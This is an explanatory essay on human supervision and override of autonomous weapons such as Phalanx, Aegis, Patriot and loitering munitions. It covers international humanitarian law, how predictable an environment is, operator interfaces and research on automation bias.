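# Human Oversight and Override as Conditions for Limited Autonomous Targeting

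## Which weapons already select targets under human supervision, and how can a person stop them?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Such weapons are older than the current debate about artificial intelligence. Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that shoots down missiles at close range. The US Navy first installed it in 1980, aboard the USS Coral Sea, according to *MK 15* (U.S. Navy, 2021). Two larger systems, Aegis and Patriot, do similar work at longer range with guided missiles called interceptors. Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and launchers, and Patriot is its land-based counterpart. Nineteen countries now own Patriot, according to *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph.

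Loitering munitions, another family, are small aircraft with a warhead that circle over an area until they or their operators find a target to dive into. The Israeli Harpy has searched for and attacked enemy radars in this way since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

Many governments and experts accept some of these weapons on condition that a person supervises them and can override them. An override is any human action that prevents, aborts or ends an attack the weapon would otherwise carry out. The overrides available in practice depend on the weapon, the mode the crew runs it in, and how far the attack has gone.

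### One engagement, from detection to impact

An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against one target. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper that draws on interviews with Aegis operators, traces the steps of an engagement aboard an American warship, starting well before any target appears. Before a deployment, the crew gathers the characteristics of the threats it is likely to meet in the region and writes them into the system as "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about radar contacts. The rules refer to a contact's position, course and speed, whether it is in the air or on the sea, and its reply to an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. Such rules make up a target profile, the set of sensed features that the weapon treats as a target. The crew has plenty of time at this stage, but it has not yet seen the objects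 the rules will apply to.

When the radar detects a contact at sea, repeated returns turn it into a track with a course and a speed. Aegis can follow more than 100 tracks at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The computer then classifies each track by comparing it with the doctrine statements. It labels an aircraft friendly if the aircraft answers with an American military code, and it may label a fast, low, inbound object hostile if the object doesn't answer. An operator who doubts the label can check it against other information before anything irreversible happens.

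If the track looks hostile, the system calculates how to hit it and selects a weapon. The Navy's specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, calls this step threat-to-weapon pairing and provides for manual, semiautomatic and automatic versions of it. The missile then launches, either because someone gave permission or because nobody objected. The system assesses whether the missile hit, and after a miss it can return to weapon selection for another shot.

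Phalanx performs the same steps in one machine, and much faster. The Navy says it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, and assess whether they were destroyed, all by itself. An older fact file, the Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, also lists "cease fire" as an automatic function, so the gun can stop firing by itself too.

### Three arrangements, often in one weapon

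The usual vocabulary sorts human involvement by its place in this sequence. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the clearest definitions:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** the machine stops and waits, and the attack goes ahead only if a person approves it.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** the machine carries on by itself while a person watches, and the attack goes ahead unless that person intervenes.
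- **Human-out-of-the-loop, or unsupervised:** nobody can observe the machine and correct it in time. Scharre's example is a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner learns how it behaved only on coming home.

The first two differ in practice when the person does nothing. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, call them "management by consent" and "management by exception". If the operator is distracted, confused or cut off, the attack does not happen under management by consent but goes ahead under management by exception. For this reason Scharre treats the approval step as a natural fail-safe. In missile defence, however, inaction is also dangerous, because an incoming missile that is not intercepted can hit the ship.

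These labels describe how a weapon is used rather than the weapon itself. Aegis can detect, classify and fire without human intervention, so it could be used as a human-on-the-loop weapon, but Montgomery found that the US Navy deliberately requires a human step before an engagement. It does this through doctrine statements and the Fire Inhibit Switch, a keyed physical switch that disables the missile launchers. A ship's crew can therefore move Aegis from one category to the other by changing the doctrine statements and turning a key, without changing the software or missiles.

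Montgomery's interviews give two reasons for the break. Officers regard the decision to kill as the commander's responsibility, and they distrust the automatic mode. They do not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact, and rough weather or a cluttered coastline can make a radar detect objects that aren't there and miss real ones. This distrust is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on supervision, because the people who know the system best doubt they could foresee what it would do.

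Other weapons show the same flexibility. Phalanx engages targets automatically "while providing for manual override", according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Its manufacturer, RTX, says in *Last line of defense* that the later Block 1B version has control stations where operators can track and identify a target by eye before the gun engages. American Patriot crews ran their batteries in an automatic mode during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but were ordered to stop after friendly-fire deaths. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can fly its whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said the operator makes the final call to engage or abort, which puts the person in the loop.

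Definitions differ on whether operator-supervised weapons count as autonomous. The current US definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates autonomy with "human out of the loop" and treats supervised weapons as a separate category. Deveraux prefers to call missile defence "human-machine teaming" rather than autonomy. A claim that a country has no autonomous weapons may therefore depend on whether the speaker counts supervised weapons such as ships' guns.

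The American category of "semi-autonomous" weapons is also looser than strict human-in-the-loop control, because the operator may select a group of targets and let the munition select among them. Deveraux describes an artillery shell, Sense and Destroy Armor, that the US Army fired in Iraq in 2003. A person chose where to fire each shell, which released two submunitions on parachutes. Each submunition scanned a circle about 150 metres across, then selected and struck a vehicle that its sensors found there.

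### Five ways to stop an attack

The word "override" covers several actions that differ in timing and reach. A person can withhold approval, but only if the weapon needs it to fire. A person can also veto an attack that the weapon is preparing. Someone may be able to abort an attack while the munition is in flight. A commander can order a general cease-fire, which applies to every engagement, not just the doubtful one. The crew can also switch the system off. The effect of each action depends heavily on what the weapon fires.

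| Action | Gun (Phalanx) | Guided interceptor (Aegis, Patriot) | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold approval | Works if the crew has chosen a mode that waits | Works in the same way; on Aegis the Fire Inhibit Switch backs it up | Works if the design requires consent for each attack |
| Veto before firing | Works until the first round leaves | Works until launch | Works until the final dive, while the link holds |
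| Abort in flight | Impossible for rounds in the air; the crew can only cut the burst short | Depends on the missile: it must accept a destruct command, or need guidance that the crew can cut off | Works if the link holds and the munition accepts a late command |
| General cease-fire | Prevents further bursts | Prevents further launches; missiles in flight need a separate abort | Reaches only munitions still in contact |
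| Switch off | Stops the gun and removes the ship's last defence | Stops launches and may end the defence of a whole area | Switching off the control station does not stop a munition already in the air |

The Navy says the Phalanx gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft, or 75 a second. Continuous fire would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds. A supervisor who needs even three seconds to react to a wrongful burst has let about 225 rounds go, and they cannot be recalled. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* explains that the land-based version, which protects military bases from rockets and mortar shells, fires rounds that destroy themselves if they miss. This protects people on the ground from falling rounds, but not an aircraft that the gun has hit by mistake.

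Guided interceptors differ only partly from the gun's all-or-nothing pattern. According to Deveraux, the machine may fire without approval in certain modes, and the operator can intervene until launch. Aborting after launch would require a missile that can receive and obey a command, and enough flight time for someone to notice the error and send one. At the short ranges where automatic fire matters most, having enough time is the harder condition to meet.

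A loitering munition gives its supervisor the most time, because it may circle for many minutes before it attacks. It also depends most on communications. According to Just Security, a person mostly piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition, and gave up control only for the final dive. These versions could also keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link, and a person who changed their mind after that could not stop them. The Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack targets where jamming blocks all radio control, and none of the five actions would work on it there.

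Scharre's measure of "damage potential" is useful for comparing these cases. It is the harm a failing system could do before a person takes corrective action, and it grows with the danger of the task and the setting, and with the delay between failure and correction. An override button shortens that delay only if someone presses it in time, and it does not make the task less dangerous.

### The case for limited autonomy, and the terms attached to it

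The military argument for letting a machine fire first rests on speed and numbers. Deveraux writes that there may be only seconds between acquiring an incoming missile and having to hit it, and that the response is often beyond what a human can manage. Montgomery illustrates this with an invented attack in the South China Sea. A destroyer has its Aegis system set to require permission, missiles arrive at three times the speed of sound, and the crew has less than five seconds left when the alarm sounds. The story assumes that the automatic mode would have saved the ship, which her interviewees doubted. But the arithmetic behind it is sound. A crew that took five seconds to approve each of twelve shots would need a minute, during which a missile at that speed covers about 60 kilometres.

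Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The version in force until 2023 let the Department of Defense use supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but never to select people as targets. Cowen and Williams otherwise prefer requiring an operator's consent, because it keeps operators engaged, but they make an exception when almost no time remains.

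The argument from speed also weakens the safeguard. If nobody has time to approve a shot, a supervisor may not have time to veto one either. Deveraux accepts the force of this objection and concludes that the most important human role comes before the engagement, in choosing the parameters, position and moment of activation. A partial answer is that a supervisor need act only on the wrong shots, perhaps one in a dozen, while an approver must act on all of them. This helps when there are many targets at once, but much less when a single attack is over in seconds, since the supervisor still has to spot the error and stop it.

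International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, still applies when attacks happen quickly. It places three basic duties on those who plan and carry them out.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. A crew using a weapon that works from a target profile can meet this duty only if the profile picks out military targets in the place where they use the weapon.

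Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The balance can change after someone activates the weapon, for instance when a ferry sails into the area.

The principle of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A working override is one way to do this.

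Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, set out an approach that many proposals now follow. Because the surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon, its user does not know exactly what it will strike, where or when. To compensate, they combine limits on the weapon (which targets, how long, over what area), limits on the setting (such as keeping to places without civilians), and a person able to supervise and intervene. Scharre, who writes about safety and leaves the law aside, reaches much the same conclusion. He takes control to consist of predicting what a system will do and correcting it when the prediction fails, and he thinks the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable in "limited, controlled contexts".

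These safeguards depend on one another. A weapon with a narrow target profile makes few errors in an empty stretch of sea, and the supervisor is there to catch the ones its planners did not foresee. Near a busy coast, the same weapon would make many more errors, and the supervisor would find them harder to spot.

Newer weapons make every part of this supervision harder. Aegis follows rules that its crew wrote, whereas a machine-learning model relies on patterns learned in training. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that a model trained in one environment will give confident but wrong answers in another, and argues that on-the-loop oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions". That claim is too broad for a gun that guards a ship in open water, but it is a more serious objection to the uses Deveraux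 expects next, such as a protective swarm of small drones over ground troops. An operator would supervise the swarm from a tablet, and the commander could remove that supervision if the unit came under attack.

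## When is an environment predictable enough for limited autonomy?

A supervisor can catch only a few errors, so limited autonomy requires a setting where the weapon makes few. People usually call such a setting predictable, but the word covers three conditions, and a weapon can meet one and fail another.

### Reliability, response and surroundings

Reliability is how often the weapon functions as designed, with the radar detecting the missile, the fuse working, and the interceptor flying where the computer steers it. The weapon's response is foreseeable if a user who knows what the sensors will register can tell what the weapon will do. Its surroundings are foreseeable if the sensors will encounter only things the user has planned for.

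*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes reliability from foreseeability because a failure may itself be predictable. For example, a crew can plan around a gun that jams whenever the temperature drops below minus 20 degrees.

A landmine has the reverse problem. It can be perfectly reliable, with a known response to a footstep, but nobody knows who will step on it. Armies tried to control the surroundings with fences and warning signs. Boulanin and colleagues note that these measures failed to reduce the risk to civilians, and in 1997 a treaty banned anti-personnel mines. Even a very simple weapon can therefore be dangerous in ways that improving the weapon would not fix.

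Safety arguments often assume that the weapon is reliable. In his paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Scharre assumes that it can perform its basic functions under most conditions. He concedes that this may depend on the operating environment, the set of targets and how long the weapon operates alone. The same three factors determine how predictable the surroundings are, so a change of setting can make the weapon less reliable and its surroundings harder to predict.

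Foresight also depends on the person using the weapon. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) conclude in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of research by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that predictability varies with the surroundings and with the user's capacity to understand the system, so no one can measure it once and for all. A crew that has operated a gun in the same waters for months can foresee things that its replacements cannot. A predictable environment is therefore a place and period in which people can foresee what objects will be present and how the weapon will respond to them, well enough to limit the effects of its use.

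According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), users who activate an autonomous weapon must judge at that moment every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time until it stops operating. A weapon left on for a week therefore needs a forecast that holds for the whole week. Users must also allow for changes that they could reasonably foresee. This duty follows from the view that an attack begins at activation. On a rival view, which Boulanin and colleagues describe, an attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. The ICRC prefers activation because the law requires a human judgement, and activation is the last point at which a person is sure to make one.

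*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) grants that these weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours, but holds that a focus on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes. That is a fair reply to the view that predictability is enough, because a commander could use a predictable weapon to destroy a hospital deliberately. It doesn't refute the more modest claim that a well-meaning crew cannot protect civilians from a weapon whose effects it can't foresee.

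### What each limit buys

Boulanin and colleagues' scheme combines limits on the weapon, limits on the setting and human supervision. Besides limiting targets, area and time, users can restrict the effects of the munitions and set the conditions under which the weapon shuts itself down. They can also change the setting, for example by closing a stretch of sea to civilian ships or putting barriers and warning signs around a site.

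Participants in a 2019 workshop tested the scheme on fictional but realistic cases on land, at sea and in the air, and found no single mix of controls that suited them all. The controls can partly substitute for one another. If the crew cannot observe or control the surroundings, the weapon needs tighter limits and closer supervision. If missiles arrive too fast for anyone to supervise properly, the limits on the weapon and the place must be stricter to compensate. Boulanin and colleagues think that a weapon aimed only at objects might need no live supervision in a few narrow circumstances, but they expect most combat to be too changeable for limits on the weapon to be enough on their own.

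A limit on target type reduces the number of objects that can trigger an attack. If a gun's profile covers only small objects approaching at more than twice the speed of sound, a fishing boat cannot trigger it. But something the planners did not anticipate may still fit the profile, and people may be standing next to a correctly identified object.

A smaller area contains fewer objects, and a crew can survey it before activating the weapon. But objects move, and a boundary on a map does not keep anyone out unless somebody enforces it. Missed rounds and debris can also land outside the boundary.

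A shorter activation period gives the surroundings less time to change and requires the crew to check them again before renewing permission. It does not protect against mistakes present from the start, such as a badly written target profile, which can cause a wrongful attack in the first minute.

A limit on the number of engagements works differently. It restricts how often a weapon can repeat an error, without changing the chance of error in each attack. If a software fault makes a weapon mistake a delivery van for a missile launcher, the same fault will probably make it mistake the next van too, and a limit of one engagement prevents the second attack. The same limit would be useless or fatal for a ship under attack by twelve missiles. Such limits therefore suit weapons that search for targets much better than weapons that defend a crew.

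### Why the ICRC wants targets that are military "by nature"

The choice of target also affects how long a legal judgement stays correct. Under IHL, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, missiles, military radars and warships contribute by their nature. A hill may contribute by its location, a hotel because troops are sleeping in it, and a bridge because the enemy is about to cross it.

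The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, because other objects can stop being lawful targets after someone activates the weapon. A warship on patrol will almost certainly still be a warship the next day. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), gives the contrasting example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move its personnel. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries them, but it loses that status when it returns to purely civilian work. A weapon activated before then, with that type of bus in its target profile, could still strike it because its shape, heat and speed have not changed.

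Sensors can also distinguish military equipment from civilian objects more easily in some environments than in others. In the ICRC's comparison, a weapon triggered by the sound, shape and course of one type of enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but a weapon meant for utility trucks commandeered by enemy soldiers may well attack the same trucks when fleeing civilians are driving them. The law also presumes, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is civilian, and it is not obvious how a weapon using a profile built from shape and speed could apply that presumption.

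Some experts at the 2019 workshop saw these as engineering problems that better weapons could one day overcome. This is plausible for the submarine and the merchant ship, since a better sensor would tell them apart more often. It is much less plausible for the bridge, which becomes a target because of what the enemy intends to do. Evidence of that intention may be an intercepted order or a pattern of troop movements many kilometres away.

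Even so, the restriction leaves several problems unsolved. A tank parked beside a school is military by nature, but destroying it may still cause excessive civilian harm. Destroying an abandoned tank may offer no military advantage, and the crew of a damaged one may be trying to surrender. Sensors also detect a tank's signature, not its legal status, so a friendly tank of the same model would match. The restriction also has a military disadvantage, since an army bound by it could not send autonomous weapons after requisitioned trucks, however much ammunition they carried. This disadvantage may help explain why the restriction, which appeared in earlier versions of the UN text, was missing from the July 2026 draft.

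### A worked example: the unexpected vessel

Suppose a ship activates an autonomous gun in a quiet stretch of sea. Past traffic suggests that an unexpected civilian vessel enters the area once in 50 hours on average. If arrivals are independent of one another and the average stays constant, the chance of at least one arrival in *t* hours is

1 − e^(−*t*/50)

For a 2-hour activation this comes to about 4%, and for 24 hours to about 38%. The crew can lower the figure by shortening the activation or shrinking the area. If traffic crosses the area evenly from all directions, the number of vessels entering is proportional to the length of the boundary, so doubling the radius doubles the arrival rate from one vessel in 50 hours to one in 25.

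| Average time between arrivals | Chance of at least one in 2 hours | Chance of at least one in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 4% | 38% |
| 25 hours (radius doubled) | 8% | 62% |
| 5 hours (new shipping route) | 33% | 99% |

An unexpected vessel would trigger a wrongful attack only if it matched the target profile. If one in a hundred did, wrongful triggers would occur about once in 5,000 hours, and the chance of one during a 24-hour activation would be roughly 0.5%. Over a hundred such days, the chance of at least one would rise to 38%. A captain may therefore accept the risk of a single activation, while the ministry that buys the weapon for the whole fleet may not accept the cumulative risk.

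Splitting one 24-hour activation into twelve two-hour activations leaves the total risk at 38% if the crew reactivates the system each time without checking the radar. Shorter activations reduce the risk when the crew checks the radar before each one and waits if a vessel is approaching.

Arrivals are independent if the crew can't use one to predict the next. This assumption fails in an evacuation, because when people flee a port, the first boat is a sign that many more are coming. If boats come only in groups of ten, and a group arrives on average once every 500 hours, the long-run average is still one boat every 50 hours, and the chance of seeing any boat on a given day falls to about 5%. But when a group does arrive, ten boats full of civilians enter the area together. Neither the average nor the chance of "at least one" arrival shows this.

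A new shipping route breaks the other assumption, that the average time between arrivals stays constant. Vessels may still arrive independently, but far more often. If a blockade elsewhere diverts merchant traffic and the average drops to five hours, the risk of a vessel arriving within 2 hours rises from 4% to 33%. A crew working from last year's records would not know that the risk had changed.

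The most troubling changes are those caused by the fighting itself. A navy is most likely to switch on its automatic defences when an attack threatens, which is also when civilians are most likely to flee, so peacetime traffic counts understate the danger at those times. The weapon can also cause changes. After a gun hits one vessel, for example, others may turn towards it to rescue survivors. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) lists systems that alter their own surroundings among the sources of uncertainty.

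### Enemies who learn the target profile

An enemy can also send an unexpected vessel on purpose and choose when it arrives, which makes a probability estimated from past traffic nearly useless.

An enemy who knows or guesses the target profile can disguise a launcher so that it no longer matches, put out decoys that do match so that the weapon wastes its ammunition, or try to provoke an attack on something protected, for example by steering a warship close behind a ferry. Boulanin and colleagues judged in 2020 that militaries could safely use unsupervised autonomous weapons only in known, highly predictable or controllable settings, where the situation was unambiguous or the enemy had no chance to use these tricks. Few wars are fought in such settings. The ICRC calls autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime, because of hacking, false signals and unforeseen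 interactions with other systems, including the enemy's.

To foresee how an autonomous weapon will respond, a user has to know how its sensors work and what defeats them. The ICRC compares this with ordinary guided bombs. A commander must know whether a bomb is guided by satellite or by laser, because false signals can mislead satellite guidance and smoke can block a laser. Not knowing the sensors' weaknesses is more serious with an autonomous weapon, because interference with them affects which target it selects as well as its aim.

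A simple, narrow, stable target profile makes the weapon's behavior easier for both its crew and the enemy to predict. Changing the profile often would make the weapon harder for the enemy to predict, but it would also give the crew less time to test and understand each new set of rules.

Deception is least harmful when the target profile relies on physical behavior that is hard to fake. An incoming anti-ship missile must be fast and must head for the ship, and anything else that does so is probably dangerous. Profiles that rely on appearance are the most vulnerable, because paint, nets and inflatable copies are cheap.

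### Learned classifiers and unfamiliar data

A learned classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts images or signals. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that Aegis and Patriot, which run on written rules, have also had tragic accidents, but that investigators could follow the logic afterwards. Nobody wrote the rules that a trained network follows, and its designers may be unable to explain why it produced a given answer.

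This makes the response harder to foresee, even when the software is frozen and always gives the same output for the same input, because the user cannot list every input in advance. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that a tiny change in input can drastically alter the output, that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee the behaviour, and that nobody can test every condition. An engineer can check an if-then rule about speed just above and below its threshold and be fairly confident about the rest, but a learned classifier may put two photographs that look identical to a person into different classes, and no one has specified the boundary between those classes.

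AI systems are less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings. ARI warns that a model can give confident but wrong answers, and offers the example of one trained on overhead images of Houston, which would not perform well on images of Russia or Germany because the landscape differs. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) names poor reliability in unfamiliar environments as one of the new risks of weapons that use AI for targeting. Other AI systems have the same problem. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025), which covers AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, identifies an unpredictable environment as the main challenge to reliability in operation. The difficulty comes from the gap between how much the surroundings can change and how far the system can adapt.

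None of this determines how large the error will be for a particular weapon. A classifier trained on thousands of images of warships, from the same waters and in every season, might do very well there. Limits on area and target type also help, because they keep the inputs close to the classifier's training examples. But the right examples are hard to get, because a military needs images of a strait in wartime, with smoke, burning ships, camouflage and panicked traffic, as well as images of it empty. UNIDIR warned that harsh, changing and hostile conditions obstruct the collection of such data, so users cannot always expect the performance they saw in testing. In 2025 it again listed the quality, availability and bias of data among the causes of unpredictable and potentially harmful results.

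The planner knows that the weapon will fail at some point, but not how. Spazian and colleagues write that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a technical failure that no one could specifically have anticipated, yet knowing that all autonomous systems fail may itself be a reason to anticipate harm. A sensible planner would therefore keep the weapon away from places where such a failure could kill many people. Testing can reduce the uncertainty, but only for conditions similar to those tested.

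The ICRC is stricter about weapons whose software keeps learning after activation. Such a weapon may apply force in ways its user could not foresee, and the ICRC regards it as probably indiscriminate by nature, which would make it unlawful everywhere. It has similar doubts about complex swarms, whose members can interact to produce behaviour that none of them shows alone. The objection to continued learning does not apply to a classifier that is frozen before activation, but its users must still understand it well enough to foresee its effects.

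### Open sea, fenced base, front line, city

Boulanin and colleagues suggest judging a setting by how predictable it is, how well users can observe it, how far they can control it, and what an adversary can do to interfere. The table applies these criteria to four typical settings.

| Setting | What may enter unforeseen | What the crew can observe and control | What an enemy can do |
|---|---|---|---|
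| Open sea | The occasional ship, small boat or aircraft | Radar covers a wide area, though small boats are harder to detect; an exclusion zone works if someone enforces it | Use decoys or imitate civilian traffic |
| Fenced base | Few people or vehicles on the ground; aircraft and drones overhead | Cameras, gates and barriers on the ground; weaker control of the air | Fire from outside the fence, or fly drones that resemble friendly ones |
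| Front line | Wounded or surrendering soldiers, medics, friendly troops, remaining civilians | Patchy observation and little control beyond its own positions | Jam links, set out decoys and change tactics from day to day |
| City | Civilians and civilian vehicles, constantly | Buildings block the view; the crew can clear a street at best | Hide among civilian traffic |

The sea is a predictable environment only where there is little civilian traffic. A narrow strait with ferries, fishing boats and an airway overhead is more like a city, and a ship can sail from open water into such a strait in an afternoon without anyone changing the weapon's settings.

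A fence controls which people and vehicles enter an area, but it helps less than it might seem with a gun that shoots down mortar shells, because the gun points at the sky. That use is fairly predictable because few civilian objects fly like a mortar shell. A fence would help more with a gun turret aimed at intruders, but judging people is much harder than recognizing a shell. The turrets that Boulanin and colleagues examined in 2020 left that decision to a human.

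The front line is the hardest case to judge. Suppose a munition spends ten minutes searching for tanks in a two-square-kilometre area that civilians have left. If the army has good evidence that the civilians have gone, this meets much of what the ICRC asks for, because the targets are military by nature and the attack is tightly limited in place and time. But both sides may drive the same model of tank, an armoured ambulance may share its chassis, and the enemy will be jamming the supervisor's link. The army could accept the first two risks if it kept the area clear of its own vehicles and known medical routes. The jamming is harder to deal with, because it stops the supervisor from intervening when the forecast of conditions in the area turns out to be wrong.

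Most controls on a weapon's surroundings fail in a city, so cities should be considered too unpredictable for weapons that search for vehicles. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against military vehicles where its user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. The same street can still be predictable enough for an active protection system, a device on a tank that destroys incoming rockets just before they hit, because almost nothing in civilian life resembles its targets. The danger is that the blast and fragments can injure anyone standing near the tank. Operators can switch existing systems off when the surroundings make their use a problem, but the tank then goes without that protection.

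## What does a person need in order to approve each attack meaningfully?

Where the surroundings change too much for limits on the weapon to protect civilians, a common answer is to require a person to approve each attack. If that person does nothing, the weapon does not attack, but if they approve a wrongful attack, it goes ahead. The approval step therefore protects civilians only if the person can recognize a wrongful attack and is willing to refuse it.

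Suppose a loitering munition classifies a truck as a missile launcher and sends its operator a request to strike. The truck may instead be a crane lorry with its boom folded down, and the operator can press "approve" either way. For that approval to be a judgement, the operator needs independent information, time, training, authority to refuse, freedom from punishment for refusing, and a workload light enough to let them question the classification.

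### Six conditions for a real decision

An operator who sees only a box labelled "launcher" has no basis for judging whether the label is right. They need information that doesn't depend on the classifier's conclusion, starting with the image itself. The image can help them notice that the classifier has misread it, but a good decoy will fool the operator too. A scout's report or last month's photograph of the site would help with both misreadings and decoys, because neither source relies on the munition's camera.

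The operator also needs enough time to examine this information and ask for more when it is unclear. An incoming missile may leave almost no time, while a parked truck may leave an hour. A schedule based on the average case will allow too little time for doubtful cases, which most need a person's judgment.

Training has to cover more than how to use the controls. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a UNIDIR study that draws on interviews with designers and psychologists, Puscas (2022) argues that operators need a good mental model of the system before they use it, including where it is weakest. People tend to carry over habits from older equipment, so a familiar-looking screen can mislead them. If the software keeps learning after training ends, their mental model goes out of date.

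Authority to refuse means that the operator's "no" stops the attack without anyone else's agreement. If a commander has already decided and the operator only carries out the order, the commander is the one who approves the attack and therefore needs the information and the time.

Formal authority to refuse an attack means little if refusing damages the operator's career. The penalty may be informal, as when a unit praises people for the number of targets they clear. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which should make refusal easier. War can reverse this, because a real launcher that the operator spares may kill comrades that evening, while nobody may ever find out that a destroyed "launcher" was a crane.

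Workload affects how carefully an operator can judge each request. An operator who receives 30 requests an hour has two minutes for each. If one takes ten minutes to resolve, the other 29 get about 100 seconds each. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and ask for permission along the way. After approving many harmless requests, users stop paying close attention. The stakes are usually lower than in targeting, but the operator of a weapon that is nearly always right would also get used to approving its requests.

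### What the screen has to show

Puscas uses a standard account of situation awareness with three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The operator in the valley must see the truck and the people around it, understand that the road leads to a village market, and foresee where the truck will be when the munition arrives. A label on a box helps only with the first level. The operator must also be able to see the weapon's state, predict what it will do, and influence it.

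An interface needs to show the evidence behind the label, with the date of each item, because a photograph from ten years ago can look as convincing on a screen as one from this morning.

It should also show uncertainty, which is difficult to do well. Some designers have proposed displaying a figure such as "87% probability" that the target is legitimate. Puscas doubts that this would help much. The operator would still have to judge whether 87% is enough to attack without knowing what the other 13% consists of, and might decide differently if the screen said "13% uncertain".

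A percentage calculated from test data can also be badly wrong where the mix of traffic is different. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of launchers and 2% of ordinary trucks. If one truck in ten is a launcher, about 83% of the trucks it flags are launchers. If only one in 200 is, the figure for the same classifier falls to 18%. Still, Puscas reports studies in which showing a system's uncertainty improved people's performance, including when they had to take over from it. A more useful display might name the alternative ("possibly a crane lorry") and the reason for doubt ("rear of vehicle hidden").

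The display should also mark gaps in what the sensors can see. A map that shows no people may mean that the area is empty, that trees are hiding people, or that the camera last covered the area an hour ago. Unless the display distinguishes these cases, the operator may mistake missing information for evidence that the area is empty.

Finally, the operator needs to see nearby civilian objects, such as schools, clinics and water plants, along with their distance from the target and the blast radius. A classifier trained to find launchers will not mark these objects unless its designers add that function. Without this information, the operator can judge whether the target is military but not whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

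All this information takes time to read, so adding more to the screen can make an attack harder to judge. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. Puscas warns against reading this as a demand for simplicity, because many specialists think that a simple display just hides a system's complexity. Automatic explanations of the machine's reasoning can overwhelm users, persuade them when they should check further, and add work during combat. Relieving the operator of other tasks is a safer way to help. Studies of reconnaissance drones found that operators wanted to "fly the camera" rather than the aircraft, so designers built interfaces that removed direct control of roll, pitch and yaw.

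### How often people accept wrong advice

Even with good information on the screen, people may defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) describes an experiment on how about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice on a simple military task.

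Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then classified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

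Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology and that more knowledge corrects this. People who were better at the task also followed the AI less often. Those who got every practice picture right changed their answer to match its advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

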